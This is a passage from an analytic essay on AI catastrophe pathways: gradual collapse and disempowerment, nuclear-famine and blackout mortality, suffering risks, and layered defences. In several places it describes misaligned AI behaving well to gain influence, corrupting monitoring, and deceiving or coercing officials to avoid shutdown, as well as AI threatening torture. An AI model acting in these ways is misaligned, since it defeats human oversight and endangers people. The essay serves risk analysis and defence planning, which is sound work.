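The weakest part of the accumulative hypothesis is the claim that the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, so a local crisis can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. That's a good reason to expect a wider collapse, but it doesn't explain why the survivors could never rebuild. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites an earlier argument that a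 collapse without recovery is possible but extremely improbable.

Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which accumulated harms cause a catastrophe that isn't existential. This version needs less evidence, and on an equivalence view it could be nearly as important, because billions of people might still suffer or die early.

### When society no longer needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, but also just by doing the work and thinking that keep the systems running. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

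In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of it. Shops sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. If AI did that work, people would no longer earn the wages that let them shape what the economy produces.

Culture also depends on people. A belief that ruins everyone who holds it usually disappears with them, which has limited how harmful beliefs can become. AI systems that created and spread ideas among themselves would remove this limit. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Posts and news stories about Sydney became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could make another company's model behave similarly.

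States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator depends on guards, who can refuse an order. Governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes tend to be less responsive to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of governments funded by AI profits. Automated police and armies would also make it much harder to protest or revolt.

No AI has to seek power for any of this to happen. Companies and countries that insist on human approval for every decision may fall behind faster rivals. People also stop learning skills they expect AI to make worthless, which makes them easier to replace. A solution in one area can create a weakness in another. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would rely on the state for money when it no longer needed their taxes.

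Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, but they control a shrinking part of the economy and have little say in government. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy world because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. They might be unable to afford food even if entertainment is almost free.

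People could then die out without anyone having decided to kill them. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 put the chance of extinction through such a gradual handover at 50 percent. He thought the handover would most likely happen between 2030 and 2040, and that the last people would die between 2040 and 2050. "Gradual" can therefore mean a decade or two. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) likewise points out that the process is gradual only compared with a sudden takeover, and may not take many years.

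### How breakdown differs from disempowerment

The two processes would be very different to live through.

| | Gradual collapse | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Stop working | Work without needing people |
| Suffering | Grows with each disruption, then rises sharply after the trigger | May stay low for years, but could end in severe poverty |
| Warning signs | Outages, market crashes and unrest | Loss of influence, which prosperity may hide |
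| Endpoint | A ruined civilization that nobody can rebuild | Permanent loss of control, possibly followed by extinction |
| Main obstacle to recovery | People have no working institutions to help them | Working institutions ignore or resist them |

Humanity could lose its future through a comfortable disempowerment that caused hardly any suffering, while a collapse from which people recovered could cause terrible suffering but leave that future intact. On the further-loss view, the disempowerment would usually be worse, but someone who cared only about suffering and early death would consider the collapse worse.

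Researchers don't always distinguish gradual collapses that need a triggering event from those that don't. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as a weakening of resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. But its detailed example is an AI-dominated economy in which people lose their jobs and can't afford to survive. That could happen without a critical event, and a society that prepared only for sudden shocks might not prevent it.

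Paul Christiano described early versions of both processes in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the part he calls "going out with a whimper", AI gets steadily better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. Automated police reduce the number of complaints by suppressing them, and companies raise profits by manipulating customers. People fix such problems for a while, but eventually the system becomes too complex for them to understand. People may never reach a consensus that something has gone wrong, partly because many of them really are getting richer.

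In the scenario Paul Christiano calls "going out with a bang", some AI systems have learned to seek influence. They behave well at first because being useful is the best way to gain it. Once society depends on these systems so heavily that it couldn't recover if many failed together, the systems have less reason to cooperate. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then sets off a chain of failures. If people have been good at catching small problems, there may never have been a medium-sized one to warn them.

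Christiano's "bang" resembles Kasirzadeh's collapse, but it gives a clearer reason why people might not recover, since the survivors would have to rebuild among capable AI systems trying to keep their influence. Unlike Kasirzadeh's scenario, Christiano's requires misaligned AI.

### Why a smooth transition might still end badly

Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argues that ordinary human life could end within decades even if the arrival of superintelligence went unusually well. In *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025), Raemon assumes that AI systems are fairly kind and agree to leave the Earth to humans, that experiments on weaker systems show roughly how stronger ones will behave, and that defenses stop any system that attempts runaway self-improvement. But Raemon also assumes that nobody fully solves alignment and that no single authority governs the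 AI systems.

Raemon guesses that most biological humans would die, or die out, 10 to 80 years later. Some might be uploaded without clearly having agreed to it, or have to change themselves so much to keep up that they would no longer be recognizably human. Raemon considers both the 80-year figure and the optimistic assumptions very unrealistic.

The evolutionary argument is that digital minds will vary because they are easy to copy and modify. At least one lineage will be "grabby", meaning that it tries to take as many resources as it can, and its descendants will tend to do the same. While the solar system has unclaimed resources, everyone can grow. When those run out, the grabbiest lineages will have the most power, and the Earth will be one of the few things left to take. Because digital minds think fast, they could go through hundreds or thousands of years' worth of cultural change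 in one year.

A lineage could start very small and still overtake its rivals. If it began with a millionth of their resources, it would need about 20 more doublings than they did to catch up, which would take about 20 years if it gained one doubling on them each year.

Raemon thinks that even well-meaning people find it hard to leave a weaker group alone when it occupies something they need. In the game *Factorio*, where the player builds factories on an inhabited planet, Raemon tried not to harm the native creatures but was increasingly tempted to destroy a colony that was in the way. European empires and American settlers gave in to similar temptations.

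One objection in the discussion under the essay is that defense might be much easier than attack, in which case humans would lose the rest of the universe but keep the Earth. Another is that AI systems might turn out aligned even though nobody could prove it in advance. Raemon accepts that superintelligent AIs could also see the danger and agree on permanent safeguards, but thinks they would have to do so before grabby lineages became too strong.

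These replies show that the conclusion depends on whether anyone can enforce an agreement over the long term. Enforcement might prevent a grabby lineage from ever getting its 20 extra doublings. Without it, the first AIs' kindness won't protect people for long, since later AIs may not share it. The range of 10 to 80 years is a guess, and Raemon claims only moderate confidence in the argument.

### Resistance and the "social singularity"

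The sociological objection to gradual scenarios is that the people in them seem far too passive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for including only positive feedback, which makes each problem worse. Real societies also have negative feedback, in which a growing problem provokes a response that slows or reverses it.

His examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the farm laborers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, unions in creative industries have gone on strike over AI. He expects conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and wealth depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", whom it has pushed aside. The split could deepen if some people grow attached to AI companions and defend them while others resent systems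 that seem to limit their freedom.

Jedlička also doubts that the whole world would follow one path. The European Union regulates markets and protects workers more strongly than the United States does, while China's government keeps tighter control over its companies and public debate. AI could therefore spread at different speeds and cause different political conflicts in each place. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that countries can't differ for long if the cautious ones become too weak to compete. How much this competitive pressure matters depends on how large an advantage a country gains by giving AI more control.

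Jedlička's main proposal is that the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause a rupture. A false rumor that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, people might act on the belief that a technological singularity, a point at which AI advances explosively, is close. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a reaction powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI. Such a reaction could happen before the technology arrives, or even prevent its arrival. The reaction could also fail, and a government that crushed an uprising might be stronger afterward.

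Both earlier accounts include resistance, though they assume that it fails, so his claim that they include only positive feedback is overstated. Kasirzadeh's diagram of a gradual collapse includes temporary recoveries, and her scenario includes riots and wars. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice the problem and coordinate to stop it. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and that AI would help governments suppress unrest.

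Jedlička's historical cases don't show that resistance would succeed, and he acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Strikes and mutinies work because employers need workers and rulers need soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove these needs. Resistance would therefore have the best chance early on, while institutions still depended on people, but the loss of influence might be hard to see at that stage.

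Jedlička makes a convincing case that a slow and peaceful decline is only one possibility. Early resistance could stop the decline, and later resistance could turn it into a violent conflict. The gradual accounts may therefore underestimate both the chance of recovery and how violent a failure to recover would be. He accepts that a gradual decline could last years before a revolt interrupted it, and he doesn't offer a way to predict which path a society would take.

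### Whether everyone would lose power

Tom Davidson makes a different objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either require misaligned AI or leave a small group of humans in power. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AIs earned wages, governments could tax them heavily and give the money to people. Most humans might lose their influence, but Davidson doesn't see how the same process would disempower presidents and the heads of AI companies. With honest AI advisers, these few dozen people would know what was coming and could agree to prevent it.

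He guesses that if humans solved technical alignment, everyone losing power would be about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. He also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. During the years of gradual disempowerment, millions of AI systems would be working on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. They would probably solve it unless they were sabotaging the work, in which case people would face power-seeking AI instead.

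Defenders of the gradual account reply that people can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has very little say in how the government spends them. Owners of AI companies could similarly keep their titles while their systems made every important decision. But British kings didn't lose their power smoothly. Parliament fought a civil war against one and beheaded him, and later drove another from the throne. The example therefore supports the claim that formal and real power can separate, but not that rulers would let this happen without resisting.

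Another reply is that people who live on investments may be less secure than workers. A worker who loses their savings can still earn a wage. If nobody needs human labor, a person whose property is seized may have nothing to fall back on, so their life depends on a state that will protect property and pay benefits.

Davidson also builds the strongest version of the argument he can. In it, about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs compete for customers. People prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks, and adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control. The few who object keep some wealth, but their share shrinks. This scenario is more plausible than one in which nobody is told anything, because people have access to the truth and many choose not to hear it.

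If Davidson is right that an elite would keep control, most people might notice little difference. They would lose their influence in the same way, and could be just as poor or just as comfortable. The outcome would still differ, because some humans could decide what happened next. Whether it was an existential catastrophe would depend on how permanent their rule was and what they did with it.

### Telling slow erosion from ordinary disruption

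Davidson thinks people can deal with much of gradual disempowerment as it emerges, when they will understand it better and have stronger AI to help. That works only if they recognize it in time, which could be difficult because recessions, outages and job losses are common and most don't lead to collapse.

The most useful evidence of a gradual collapse would be how well society recovers from shocks. If shocks of similar size caused more damage each time, spread to more sectors and took longer to repair, resilience would probably be falling. In the equation above, people take more than twice as long to recover from a small shock when they do 60 percent of the exploration as when they do 80 percent. As their share approaches 50 percent, recovery almost stops. Performance in normal times is a much poorer guide, as *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* also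 concludes. A company might look more productive than ever even though its staff could no longer do the work if its AI systems failed.

Large shocks are rare and no two are alike, so it may take years to see a trend. Kasirzadeh leaves open which early signals would show that society was nearing a critical threshold, and suggests computer simulations as a next step.

Good recovery would be weak evidence against gradual disempowerment, because AI-run institutions might recover better than human ones. Researchers would have to measure who makes decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labor and capital, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money it spends without supervision. They also suggest tracking the complexity of laws, since people can't easily influence laws they don't understand.

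Wages could be a misleading indicator. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete. A fall in labor's share of GDP would also be ambiguous, since power could be moving to AI or only to human owners.

How much people rely on AI is also hard to interpret. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI systems, argues that following AI advice is disempowering only when it has certain effects, such as distorting people's view of reality or leading them to make value judgments that aren't really their own. The study connects this to the wider danger through competition, because teams of humans and AI could outperform people working alone even if the teams' work reflected human values less well.

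*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) formally models part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, treating reliance on AI advice as something that changes over time. In the model, an AI that can only give advice may still erode people's power if it is pursuing some other goal. Measuring the same people's trust in AI repeatedly would therefore be more informative than surveying it once. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests similar long-term studies for armed forces, where commanders might not notice they were losing control until they had already given up their authority.

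The most direct test of whether people are losing influence is whether they can still change course. They can if voters decide to limit AI in some area and the limits take effect, even if AI has taken many of their jobs. But when officials can't enforce such limits without the systems they restrict, people are losing influence despite a booming economy.

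## War, breakdown and prolonged suffering along the way

Sudden takeovers and gradual declines could both bring war, hunger, power failures and repression. These harms could begin before anyone lost control of AI and continue long afterward, and people would suffer them even if humanity eventually recovered.

| Source of harm | Sudden takeover | Gradual collapse | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
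| War between states | Beforehand, if one state fears another's lead | Before or after the final shock | If states compete for land and energy |
| Fighting between people and AI | If an AI attacks too early or meets resistance | Only if misaligned systems take part | If people revolt |
| Loss of power, food and medicine | During the attack, or when people try to shut the AI down | After the final shock | If people can no longer afford them |
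| Long powerlessness or repression | If the AI spares people or needs their labor | Under growing surveillance before the shock | Throughout |

### War over a rival's lead

A government that expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI might attack while it still could, even if it believed the rival's AI would be obedient. In *AI 2027*, two misaligned AIs encourage such fears on both sides before they arrange a peace deal, and a frightened government could have attacked before the deal was made.

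One argument against a nuclear first strike is that it would also ruin the attacker. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) traces this idea, "self-assured destruction," to the astrophysicist Carl Sagan, who argued in the 1980s that smoke from an enemy's burning cities would cool the whole planet. The attacker's harvests would fail even if the enemy hardly retaliated. But a government that expected to lose its independence forever might take that risk, especially if its advisers doubted that the smoke would rise high enough to cause such cooling.

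### How famine would spread deaths over years

In 2022, the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues estimated how many people would go hungry after six possible nuclear wars, each lasting a week. Five were between India and Pakistan, and in the largest, the United States and its allies fought Russia. The wars would send from 5 million to 150 million metric tons of soot into the upper atmosphere.

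Xia and colleagues used a climate model to calculate changes in temperature, rainfall and sunlight. They fed the results into models of major crops and ocean fishing, and worked out how many calories each country would have. They assumed that people would use up all stored food in the first year, that international food trade would stop, and that people would eat half of the grain normally used as animal feed. In the calculation, each country feeds as many people as it can on 1,911 calories a day and gives the rest nothing.

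| Soot (million metric tons) | Warheads | Killed directly | Without food by the end of the second year | Hunger's share of the total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million | 90% |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million | 95% |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 94% |
| 37 | 250 | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 94% |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 94% |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 94% |

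The three wars with 250 warheads differ in the size of the bombs. The last column assumes that everyone without food dies. It also counts some people twice, because Xia and colleagues didn't subtract those killed by the bombs from those who needed food. Even so, hunger would kill many times more people than the bombs, and most of its victims would live in countries that weren't attacked.

People who survived the second year would still be in danger. In the largest war, crop production would be about 90 percent below normal three to four years after the fighting, and the cooling would last more than a decade.

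These totals depend heavily on how people respond. Ending food trade in 2010, without any war, would have left about 5 percent of people, roughly 350 million, without enough food from their own country. That is more than the smallest war's toll of 255 million, which assumes that people also eat some of the animal feed. Much of that toll therefore comes from the assumption that trade stops. Even with 47 million tons of soot, everyone could eat if people shared food equally worldwide, wasted none at home and ate all the grain now fed to animals.

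Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*, modeled the 150-million-ton case and found that rationing, continued trade and a rapid switch to foods such as seaweed and cold-tolerant crops could feed everyone. But they warned that conflict or economic collapse would make this harder, and an AI catastrophe could easily involve both.

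Scientists also disagree about how much soot burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere. According to Ross, they broadly accept that large amounts there would cool the planet. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at American nuclear weapons laboratories mostly don't. ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts Xia's estimates with those of Jon Reisner's team, which predicts less soot and milder effects.

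At Congress's request, a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the evidence in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). It concluded that uncertainty builds up at every step from the explosions to their effects on society. It also thought countries were more likely to use about half of their nuclear weapons than all of them. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as Xia's. The committee did not estimate deaths.

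Later work has not replaced Xia's range, and *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) still uses it. The paper's estimated change in skin-cancer deaths over a century falls from about 17,000 to 1,100 when the calculation includes famine after a large war, because so many of the people at risk would already have starved.

Brian Toon, one of Xia's co-authors, is similarly cautious about the total. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a lecture he gave at Stanford, reports that estimates of deaths in a nuclear war range from none to everyone on Earth, and that environmental damage and social breakdown could kill ten times as many people as the blasts. Ross expects a United Nations panel to publish a new assessment in 2027. For now, Xia's figures are best read as what could happen if that much soot rose and countries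 stopped trading.

### Fighting between people and AI

An AI that attacked before it was strong enough to win might start a long war, and Greenblatt points out that failed takeovers could kill many people. Some of them could die because of efforts to stop the AI. If it had spread to computers in many countries, governments might have to shut down power grids and communication networks to stop it. The AI could keep running on backup power while hospitals ran out of fuel.

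Governments might also disagree about whether to fight, as they do in the fifteen-year catastrophe. An AI could offer some of them protection in exchange for help, which would turn a fight against AI into a war among people. The kind of social conflict Jedlička expects could divide individual countries in the same way.

An AI that still depends on human infrastructure, as Sable does when it releases its disease, has reasons to limit the damage. People who relied on the same power stations would still have electricity, at least until the AI no longer needed those stations.

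### When power and medicine fail

Short power cuts kill relatively few people. On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours, and officials confirmed seven deaths. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) found no clear increase in deaths on the day itself, but estimated that over three days Spain had 167 more deaths than expected without the blackout, with a plausible range of 28 to 300.

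The increase was no longer clear over the whole week, perhaps because some very frail people had died only a few days early. Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear increase in Portugal. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) had earlier estimated 147 extra deaths in Spain but couldn't rule out zero. The mild weather may have limited deaths. After a typhoon cut power in Tokyo in 2019, deaths rose by about 11 percent over three days, compared with 2.4 percent in Spain.

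Long power failures are much deadlier than short ones. Hurricane Maria destroyed Puerto Rico's power grid in September 2017, and restoring electricity across the island took more than 200 days. According to *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*, only nine of the island's 68 hospitals had power again after a month. Officials first reported 64 deaths from the hurricane, but a government-commissioned study later raised the figure to 2,975.

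Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025), in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, compared death certificates from roughly the six months after the storm with those from the same months a year earlier. Deaths from cardiovascular disease rose from 2,656 to 3,023, and deaths from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, rose from 409 to 566. Deaths from diabetes and Alzheimer's disease also rose, but deaths from asthma and cancer did not. Total deaths rose by 1,650, but that figure doesn't account for the many residents who had left Puerto Rico. Estimates that do are about twice as high.

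Most of these people died of familiar illnesses, so an early count of victims would have missed them. Health workers interviewed for *The impact of Hurricane Maria on Puerto Rico's health system* also said they felt abandoned by the government and no longer trusted it. An AI-driven cyberattack could likewise end within a day but cause deaths for months, and a loss of trust could make recovery harder.

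The toll of 2,975 was about one in every 1,100 residents. The same rate worldwide would mean about 7 million deaths, but a global failure would probably be worse. Puerto Rico's dialysis centers could bring in generators and medical supplies from the mainland, whereas after a global failure there might be nowhere to get them.

Food would become a problem later. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, modeled a worldwide loss of infrastructure, which they think coordinated cyberattacks could cause. Farmers would have some fuel, fertilizer and pesticide left in the first year, but none after that, and most countries would then lose 25 to 50 percent of their food imports. After a nuclear war that produced 37 million tons of soot, most would lose 50 to 100 percent, mainly because the resulting cooling would hit the largest exporters hardest.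 The model cuts each country's exports in proportion to the fall in its harvest, so it doesn't account for governments that stop exporting to feed their own people.

Such failures could also make each other worse. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited nuclear exchange could disrupt food, water, power and finance far from the explosions, and overwhelm governments when people most needed them.

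None of these cases closely matches an AI catastrophe. A cyberattack would not reduce sunlight, so Xia's results apply only if AI leads to nuclear war or something that affects the climate similarly. The wars in Xia's study end after a week, but a hostile AI could keep attacking the people repairing the damage, while a helpful one could speed up the repairs. The cases are therefore better evidence of how deaths spread after a breakdown than of how many people an AI would kill.

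### Years of powerlessness

An AI or a government could also harm people for decades without killing them. This could happen under a permanent dictatorship, in a disempowered society with automated police, or after a takeover by an AI that still needed human workers.

The essay *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* compares this last case to the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs. Hernán Cortés was competing with other Spaniards and used torture to break local resistance. Competing AIs might also find torture useful as long as they needed something from people. If they depended on human labor, they could have reason to keep people alive but also to force them to work.

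A moderate harm can add up to as much as mass death if it lasts long enough. Suppose a regime makes every year of life a quarter less valuable for eight billion people. They would lose the equivalent of two billion years of life annually. Killing everyone would take away about 320 billion years, at forty per person, so the regime would do as much harm after 160 years. That total includes harm to people born under the regime. Those already alive when it began would lose only about a quarter as much as they would if it killed them.

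It is harder to say how bad powerlessness would be if people lived comfortably. Someone who thinks people should govern themselves would see a serious loss even if nobody felt unhappy.

### Knowing that everyone is about to die

In ordinary disasters, people can comfort each other by saying it isn't the end of the world. Torres points out that this would no longer be true if humanity were dying out. People who knew it might feel a hopelessness and panic that other disasters don't usually cause. Torres calls this the "no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis", which gives equivalence theorists a reason to consider extinction especially terrible without counting the lost future.

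In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man*, published two centuries ago, a pandemic leaves the narrator alone and desperately lonely. Scheffler argues that people would lose interest in much of what they value if they knew that humanity was about to end. In one of his thought experiments, everyone now alive lives out a normal life but no more children are born. Many activities would still seem pointless. For example, a scientist might not bother to start research that would take fifty years.

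Benatar's proposal to shrink the population gradually, which he calls "phased extinction", would ease the practical hardships of the last generation. But each new group of children would grow up knowing that humanity was ending.

Torres's thesis is supported mainly by arguments and fiction, because no society has known that it was the last. The surveys by Coleman and colleagues show that people care about human progress continuing, but not how they would feel if they learned it was about to stop. Some might despair, while others might spend more time with their families and worry less about the distant future.

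People would also have to know what was happening. In the one-day catastrophe, they would have almost no time to understand it. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, most people trust the AI until shortly before it kills them. People in the fifteen-year catastrophe would have much longer to despair, but they could hope for rescue for most of that time. A disaster that people wrongly believed would kill everyone might cause just as much dread as real extinction.

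This dread's share of the total harm depends on what else one counts. If it halved the value of everyone's last year, the loss would equal 4 billion years of life, about 1 percent of the 320 billion lost through early death. But an Epicurean, who would leave out the early deaths, might think the dread was a large part of what made the catastrophe bad.

### Outcomes worse than death

A suffering risk is the risk of a future in which enormous numbers of people or other minds endure intense pain for a very long time. Such a future could be worse than extinction, which would at least end human suffering.

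If computers can run conscious minds, the victims might not be human, and an AI could copy a suffering mind as easily as any other file. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* compares the danger to factory farming, which causes terrible suffering without anyone intending it. But farmers keep animals because the animals are useful, and an AI might have no use for minds that suffer. The comparison works better if an AI creates such minds for experiments or to do work.

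Threats between powerful agents could also lead to suffering. If one AI protects people and a misaligned rival wants some of its resources, the rival could threaten to torture people unless the protector gave in, and might hurt some first to show it was serious. The essay concludes that aligning just one AI could do more harm than good because it would give other AIs a reason to torture people.

That conclusion goes too far, because it ignores everything else the protector might do for people and assumes that threats would work. Let G be what the rival gains if the protector gives in, c the cost of carrying out the threat, and q the chance that the protector gives in. If the rival always carries out its threat when the protector refuses, making the threat pays only when

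q × G > (1 − q) × c

If G is 100 and c is 10, q has to be above about 9 percent. A protector that never gave in would remove the incentive only if it convinced its rivals that it would almost certainly refuse, even while they tortured people. If a rival didn't believe this, or wanted a reputation for carrying out its threats, the torture could still happen.

Some researchers, including those at the Center on Long-Term Risk, prioritize preventing such outcomes over preventing extinction. One reason is the belief that relieving extreme suffering is more urgent than ensuring that happy people exist in the future. Another is how long the suffering could last. If eight billion people suffered for a million years, they would live through 8 quadrillion bad years, 25,000 times the 320 billion good years that people now alive would lose in an extinction.

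If a year of suffering is as bad as a good year is good, the suffering would be a greater risk than extinction even if it were 10,000 times less likely. This comparison takes an equivalence view, which counts only the harm to people now alive. On a further-loss view, extinction could also prevent trillions of good lives, so the suffering would have to be much longer, more widespread or more intense to outweigh it.

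### Whether a capable AI would cause such suffering

*AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* accepts that extinction is more likely than a future of mass suffering, but it recommends talking about suffering partly because fear of hell might influence leaders who ignore warnings about extinction. A reader replied that suffering risks are more speculative and that comparing them to hell makes them easier to dismiss. The essay's evidence that AI would learn to use threats is also weak. It cites Google co-founder Sergey Brin's remark that AI models tend to do better when users threaten them, but this doesn't show that the models would threaten people.

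An AI that only wanted people out of the way would have little reason to make them suffer. Killing them quickly and without warning would give them less chance to resist. A persuasive enough AI might not have to kill anyone, because it could give people comfortable lives and encourage them to have fewer children until nobody was left. Optimists argue that people who decided to end a species of great ape would probably try to do it painlessly, perhaps with contraception, and that an advanced AI might be kinder still.

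But people have driven many species to extinction without taking such care. The comparison also assumes that the AI would care about suffering, and a misaligned AI might not. The most efficient method may not be painless either. A pathogen that killed most people quickly could still leave survivors to face hunger and further attacks.

An AI might also choose not to kill people, and some of the reasons for expecting this are fairly strong. But people can suffer for centuries only if something keeps them or their descendants alive, and an AI that was completely indifferent to humans would have no reason to do so. An AI that wanted humans to exist but didn't care how they lived could keep them in conditions they hated, which would make extinction less likely and prolonged suffering more likely.

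## What partial protection is worth in a sudden takeover

A sudden takeover would leave people little time to act, so most protection would have to be ready before it began. Partial protection could still be worth a great deal if it stopped some attacks early, lowered the death toll or left survivors who could recover.

### Three layers of defense

For humanity to die out, a disaster has to start, grow to a global scale, and then kill everyone or leave the survivors unable to carry on. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, match each step with a layer of defense. Prevention keeps disasters from starting, response keeps them from spreading, and resilience keeps some people alive and able to rebuild. The probability of extinction is

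p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that a catastrophe happens, g is the probability that it becomes global if it happens, and e is the probability that it causes extinction if it becomes global.

Suppose c is 10 percent, g is 50 percent and e is 20 percent. The risk of extinction is then 1 percent, and halving any of the three factors reduces it to 0.5 percent. But taking five percentage points off c halves the risk, while taking them off e reduces it only to 0.75 percent and taking them off g only to 0.9 percent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which factor people can halve the most times. A factor near 100 percent is usually a poor choice. For a large asteroid impact, for example, g is near 100 percent because hardly anything could keep the damage local, so it makes more sense to deflect asteroids and secure food supplies.

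They also recommend spreading a large budget over all three layers, because each layer gets harder to improve as more is spent on it. Suppose the first halving of any factor costs $1 billion, and each further halving of that factor costs twice as much as the last. Spending $3 billion on one layer would cut the risk to a quarter, while $1 billion on each would cut it to an eighth.

The formula counts only extinctions, but the layers differ more in how many lives they save than in how much they reduce extinction risk. The example also includes a 4 percent chance of a global catastrophe that humanity survives. If such a catastrophe kills 3 billion people, the expected death toll from all global catastrophes, including extinction, is 200 million. Halving g would prevent 100 million of those deaths. Halving e would prevent only 25 million, because it replaces some extinctions with disasters that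 still kill 3 billion. On a further-loss view, the two improvements could be almost equally valuable, but on an equivalence view, better response would be worth about four times as much as better resilience.

### An opponent that attacks every layer

Misaligned AI could be difficult to stop at every layer of defence. In one example classified by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, an AI learns unexpectedly fast and kills people so that they can't interfere with its goals. Nobody prevents this because the danger is unforeseen. The damage may grow in a single large step, which leaves few chances to respond. Unlike an asteroid, the AI also deliberately pursues survivors and can plan around their shelters.

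Multiplying the factors is still correct, because g and e already assume that the earlier defenses have failed. But it is a mistake to estimate each layer separately, as if it would work equally well against every AI. Suppose a takeover attempt is equally likely to come from a weak AI, which has a 10 percent chance of defeating each of the last two layers, or from a strong one, which has a 90 percent chance. The weak AI would defeat both layers 1 percent of the time and the strong one 81 percent, so 41 percent of attempts would end in extinction. Multiplying the layers' average failure rates, 50 percent each, would give only 25 percent. Shelters that halved the weak AI's chance of killing the last survivors, but didn't hinder the strong one, would lower the total only to 40.75 percent.

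Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they don't consider interactions between layers. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI could exploit these interactions. A developer might be unwilling to shut down a dangerous system, the developer might be unable to, the system might have corrupted the monitoring, or officials might disagree about whether control had been lost. If each problem had an independent one-in-ten chance, all four would occur together once in 10,000 emergencies. But a capable AI could cause all four by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people in charge.

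### Buterin's case for defense

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin says he thinks a superintelligence would find it much harder to wipe out humanity than the race ending of *AI 2027* suggests. He accepts the scenario's dates for the sake of argument, though he expects superhuman AI to take longer. He objects that one AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve, even though people in the scenario can cure cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

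Buterin estimates that better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of four. Tests that let infected people know to isolate within hours could cut it by another factor of three, and modest improvements to the immune system by another factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would reduce transmission 18-fold. If each carrier would normally infect 15 people, each would now infect about 0.8, and the outbreak would die out. Equipment that constantly checked the environment for unfamiliar genetic sequences could also detect a disease spreading without symptoms.

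He thinks a full biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous, and he doesn't claim that people would win cleanly. His calculation also leaves out mosquito-sized killer drones. But he thinks protection could be useful without ensuring victory, because an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose and might not attack if there was a high chance that the attack would partly fail.

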